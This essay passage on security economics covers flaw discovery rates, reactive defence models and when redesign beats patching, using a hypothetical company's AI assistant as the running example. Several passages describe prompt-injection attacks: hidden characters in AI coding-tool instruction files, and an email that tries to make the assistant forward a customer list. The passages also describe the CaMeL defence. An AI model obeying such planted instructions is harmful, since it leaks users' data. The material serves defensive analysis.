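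It is safer to let an AI tool add or reopen rows than to let it close them. A useless row wastes a few minutes, but if the tool wrongly closes a row, nobody may look at that threat again. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that rejects threats to components that don't exist and then asks an expert to flag any remaining false positives. Its developers had other AI models score the results, and acknowledge that such judges can share blind spots with the model that wrote them. A team that uses a second AI model to check the first runs the same risk.

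The tool also belongs in the diagram, because it reads files that an attacker may be able to change. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* reports that attackers have already used hidden characters in the instruction files of AI programming tools to manipulate the code those tools write. Similar text could make a threat-modelling tool leave something out.

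## Does the cycle end, and when is redesign better than another fix?

After three rounds of defences, attacks on Fabrikam's assistant still succeed in up to 6% of scenarios, and every round has given attackers a new target. The company could keep adding fixes for years, which makes sense if each one leaves fewer flaws to find, but less sense if a different design would make the fixes unnecessary.

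### Do flaws run out?

If a program contains a fixed number of flaws and each fix removes one, finding the next should take longer and longer. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this slowdown and found little sign of it. He used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, as it stood in May 2003. He estimated when each flaw had entered the software from the release date of the earliest version it affected. Discarding those he couldn't date left 1,391 flaws.

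He followed four systems separately, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 flaws, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. He tried to fit both straight lines and declining curves to the reports, and found no significant trend for any of the four. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only those from 1999 clearly became rarer with age. Pooling all the flaws exaggerates any decline, because recent programs can't yet have old flaws. Even so, the pooled curve implies that it takes about 2.8 years for half the flaws to come to light. (Rescorla's text gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.)

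Rescorla therefore questioned whether people should search for flaws in order to report them. Publishing a flaw lets attackers use it against everyone who is slow to patch. Keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker finds the same flaw independently, with probability p. Publishing reduces the total cost of intrusions only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here C_private is the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about the flaw, and C_public is the cost of attacks after everyone knows. If these are $1 million and $4 million, publishing helps only when p is above 80%. If automatic updates cut C_public to $500,000, a p of just over 33% is enough.

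If the supply of flaws is nearly endless, p is tiny. A reader on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla (2004) replied that the question needed more study. Rescorla's calculation also changes when attackers are already using a flaw, because publishing it then has an immediate benefit. The calculation is not a reason for an administrator to leave a known hole open.

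Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, had better data on when each flaw appeared, and reached a different answer. They studied 7.5 years of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritised security, and dated each flaw by reading old versions of the source code. Of 140 flaws, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. A model fitted to the data suggests that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered.

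The decline was slow, since the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't correct for how hard people were searching, so part of the drop may have come from researchers losing interest in old code. Effort does seem to matter, since Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people writing security fixes for Mozilla and for the Tomcat web server changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

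Longer records also show this decline. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, examined 263 flaws from 22 years of OpenBSD and 1,630 from nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both programs became more secure, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

Rescorla showed only that his data couldn't rule out a constant rate, and a decline as slow as OpenBSD's would be easy to miss with less precise dates. Old code probably does get safer if people keep searching it for flaws, while new code brings new ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each year its developers remove 20% of the remaining flaws while new code adds ten. The total falls to 90, then 82, and eventually settles at 50, where removals equal additions. Either halving the number of new flaws or doubling the share removed each year would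 lower that level to 25.

New defences are also new code, and their protective purpose doesn't make that code any safer. The code that OpenBSD added or changed in version 2.4 had 33 reported flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code. Five of its 14 flaws were in two security components, one for encryption and one for exchanging keys. The numbers are small, and Ozment and Schechter point out that more people look for flaws in security code.

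AI tools could change how many flaws are removed and how many are added. In the example, raising the share of flaws removed from 20% to 40% would lower the total to 25, but if AI also helped programmers write twice as much code of the same quality, the total would return to 50. The historical counts end in 2020 or earlier, so they can't show which effect is larger today.

Rescorla excluded automatic searching from his argument. AI may also weaken the argument, because attackers and defenders who run similar models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. That would raise p and make finding and fixing flaws early more useful.

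### Why waiting can be rational

Fabrikam can't fix everything in advance, so it has to decide which routes to protect before anyone attacks them. Böhme and Moore (2010) study this choice with a model they call the iterated weakest link. A defender faces several possible attacks and can buy a defence against each. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only guess what each attack costs the attacker. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest route still open, if it is profitable. The defender sees which route was used and can close it before the next round.

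Suppose Fabrikam has three routes to protect: email, calendar invitations and telephone calls. Each defence costs $10,000 a year. As long as a route that is profitable for attackers is open, they succeed once a year, and each success costs Fabrikam $25,000. Fabrikam doesn't know how many routes are profitable. The table shows its total costs over five years.

| Profitable routes | No defence | All three defences from the start | Wait, then close each route after an attack |
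|---|---|---|---|
| One | $125,000 | $150,000 | $65,000 |
| Two | $125,000 | $150,000 | $120,000 |
| Three | $125,000 | $150,000 | $165,000 |

With one profitable route, waiting costs $25,000 for the first attack and $40,000 for four years of the right defence. If all three cases are equally likely, waiting costs about $117,000 on average, less than either alternative. With three profitable routes, Fabrikam keeps paying for more defences while the attacks continue, so it would have done best to buy nothing.

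Böhme and Moore's example has 25 possible attacks. They compare a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more later.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences with one chance | Return on spending with one chance | Defences at the start, with more later | Rounds with an attack, with more later | Return on spending, with more later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 11 | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
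| 1 | 12 | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At an uncertainty of 1, a defender who can add defences later starts with fewer and suffers more attacks, but gets a better return by spending less to protect routes nobody would have used. At 4 or above, a defender with only one chance gives up, while one who can learn still protects something. So a company that suffers an occasional breach has not necessarily been careless. But Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own costs, not the damage to customers or others.

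A defender can also pay to learn sooner. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done before a product's release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and makes attacks more expensive. In the Fabrikam example with one profitable route, a test that identified the route in advance would let the company buy the right defence for five years at $50,000. This is $15,000 less than the cost of waiting, so the test would be worth up to that amount.

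### Learning from attacks without chasing the last one

Responding to attacks only after they happen has a bad reputation, partly because defenders often overreact to the latest one. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) shows that a more disciplined reactive method can do nearly as well as careful planning. In the paper's model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the routes through a system, and money spent on a route makes it more expensive to attack. The attacker sees this allocation before choosing a route. The defender learns that a route exists only when the attacker uses it.

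The method gives each attacked route a weight, raises that weight after every attack on the route and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Suppose each weight starts at 1 and rises by 25% per attack. After five attacks by email and two by calendar invitation, the weights are 1.25⁵ = 3.05 and 1.25² = 1.56, so email gets 66% of the budget and calendar invitations get 34%. A defender who reacted only to the latest attack might have moved the whole budget to calendar invitations. In the full method, routes that are easier to defend get larger increases, and the adjustments become smaller as attacks accumulate.

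Barth and colleagues compare this defender with one who knows the whole system from the start and chooses the best fixed division of the budget. With n routes, a budget of B and T attacks, and if each dollar of defence adds a dollar to the attacker's costs, the attacker's average profit is higher against the learning defender by at most

B × [√(ln n / 2T) + (ln n + 1) / T]

For three routes and a budget of $100,000, that is about $44,000 per attack after ten attacks, $9,500 after 100 and $2,600 after 1,000. The guarantee is therefore little use to a company that has one serious attack a year, but it could suit a bank that deals with thousands of small frauds.

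The learning defender can also do better than a planner who guesses wrong. If three routes look equally attractive but only one leads to anything valuable, a planner who divides the budget equally spends two-thirds of it on the wrong routes. The learning defender finds out from the attacks which route matters.

### When nobody can afford to wait

Both results depend on the defender surviving the first attacks. If each attack in Fabrikam's example costs L instead of $25,000, waiting costs an average of 2L + $67,000 over the three cases. Buying all three defences at the start costs $150,000, which is cheaper once L exceeds about $42,000. At $1 million an attack, waiting costs more than $2 million on average. If one attack would bankrupt the company or kill people, the defender may have no later round in which to use the lesson. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reactive methods are unsuitable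 for catastrophic attacks.

The defender also has to notice the attacks. If Fabrikam takes three years to detect attacks on its one profitable route, its five-year cost rises from $65,000 to $95,000. Under the learning method, the defender spends nothing on a route where attacks go unnoticed and more on routes where attacks are noisy, so the spending would look well directed in the defender's records.

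Barth and colleagues also assume that a defender can move money freely between defences, but a company can't take the money it spent on last year's firewall and put it into telephone training. Böhme and Moore find that when defences require a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them at the start.

Neither model allows for the possibility that a defence creates a new route, as Fabrikam's release button did. A defender who follows either method therefore still has to redraw the system after each purchase.

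### Removing the route

Another fix usually makes an attack route harder to use. A redesign can remove the route, either by taking away a privilege that the attack needs or by making a whole class of flaw impossible. A team should consider a redesign when its fixes keep addressing the same cause. For example, the SharePoint attack of 2025 was almost identical to one that Microsoft had patched against five years earlier.

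Memory-safe programming languages remove a class of flaw. In an older language such as C, a program can read or write beyond the memory assigned to it, and attackers often exploit such mistakes to run their own code. A memory-safe language prevents this, for instance by checking every position in a list before the program reads it. Such a language would have stopped CrowdStrike's sensor from reading a 21st value in a list of 20. But the sensor would also have needed to handle the resulting error safely, because an unhandled error in the kernel can still crash the computer.

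The benefit of switching to a memory-safe language depends on which flaws a team has. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, an informal analysis on a personal website, found that memory errors caused a minority of OpenBSD's security bugs, less than half the share that Microsoft and Mozilla had reported for their own software. Its author warns that the analysis isn't rigorous enough for definite conclusions, but any team can sort its own past flaws in the same way. Log4j is written in Java and React in JavaScript, both memory-safe languages, so such a switch would not have prevented Log4Shell or React2Shell.

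Rewriting old code also discards years of fixes. OpenBSD's experience suggests using the safer language for new code first, and then for old components that handle untrusted input and still produce many memory errors.

For prompt injection, the equivalent is to prevent untrusted text from choosing what an AI system does. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two AI models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads emails and documents but can't take any action. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against security rules before each action.

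Suppose a salesperson asks Fabrikam's assistant to send Vishal the delivery date from a customer's latest email. The plan is to find the email, extract the date and send it to Vishal. If the email also contains instructions to forward the customer list, they may fool the model that reads the email, but no step in the plan accesses the list. The attacker therefore gains nothing from more persuasive wording, which defeated most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

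The attacker can still put a false delivery date in the email, and Vishal will receive it. The design also doesn't suit requests such as the salesperson saying "do whatever this customer asks", because the assistant can't plan the work without first reading the untrusted text. Somebody also has to write the security rules, and too many approval requests would cause the same problem as in Fabrikam's third round.

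Restrictions of this kind can prevent a lot of useful work, as the small test of Progent showed. CaMeL works differently, so that result is only a reason to measure how much work CaMeL prevents before adopting it.

A simpler option is for Fabrikam to remove the assistant's access to the customer list and have salespeople look up contacts themselves. Tricking the assistant would then no longer expose the full list, although an attacker could still target the emails it reads.

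### A stopping rule

Another round is worthwhile only if

reduction in expected loss > cost of the round + new risk it adds

This applies the earlier net-benefit formula to the next step alone. Fabrikam has to measure the proposed defence's benefit against the system as it stands after three rounds, because the earlier defences already prevent the easiest attacks.

Suppose the company faces 20 serious attempts a year, 6% of them succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is $60,000 a year. A second detector would cut that to $30,000, and a third would cut it to $15,000. Removing access to the customer list would cut the expected loss to $5,000 a year. It would cost $100,000 up front, which is $20,000 a year over five years, plus $10,000 a year in lost convenience.

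| Next step | Yearly loss avoided | Yearly cost | New risk per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second detector | $30,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Then add a third detector | $15,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Remove access to the list instead | $55,000 | $30,000 | $2,000 | $23,000 |

If Fabrikam considers only detectors, it should buy the second and stop. Removing access is better, but once Fabrikam has the second detector, removing access would avoid only another $25,000 a year, which no longer seems to justify its yearly cost and risk of $32,000. Removing access would still be worthwhile if Fabrikam also removed the second detector, which would save $20,000 a year. A team should therefore compare redesigns with other fixes from the start and consider removing old defences as well as adding new ones.

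As with the earlier formula, Fabrikam can get the cost of a round from its bills and the fall in the success rate from its tests. The number of attempts is less certain, because logs contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. The average loss may come from a handful of past incidents.

Attackers also respond to defenders, so the number of attempts isn't fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a strategic attacker, and the best level of spending is generally much higher than in the standard Gordon–Loeb model, which has no such attacker. A defender who assumes that attacks will continue at last year's rate may therefore stop too early. A slight change in the system's initial vulnerability can also change the best decision abruptly, so it is wise to repeat the calculation with a range of values.

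The new risk is the hardest term to estimate. Past rates of faulty patches give a starting point. If a change has a 5% chance of causing harm that averages $40,000, it adds $2,000 to the expected cost. The team can add the side effects it finds in tests, but it can't estimate the cost of an attack route that nobody has discovered.

Fabrikam can instead work out how large the new risk would have to be to change the decision. The second detector avoids $30,000 of losses a year and costs $15,000, so it stops being worthwhile if it adds more than $15,000 of risk a year. A 1% yearly chance of a $1.5 million incident would cancel the benefit. That chance is plausible for a detector that opens attachments from strangers and can read everyone's mail, so Fabrikam would have to limit the detector's privileges before buying it.
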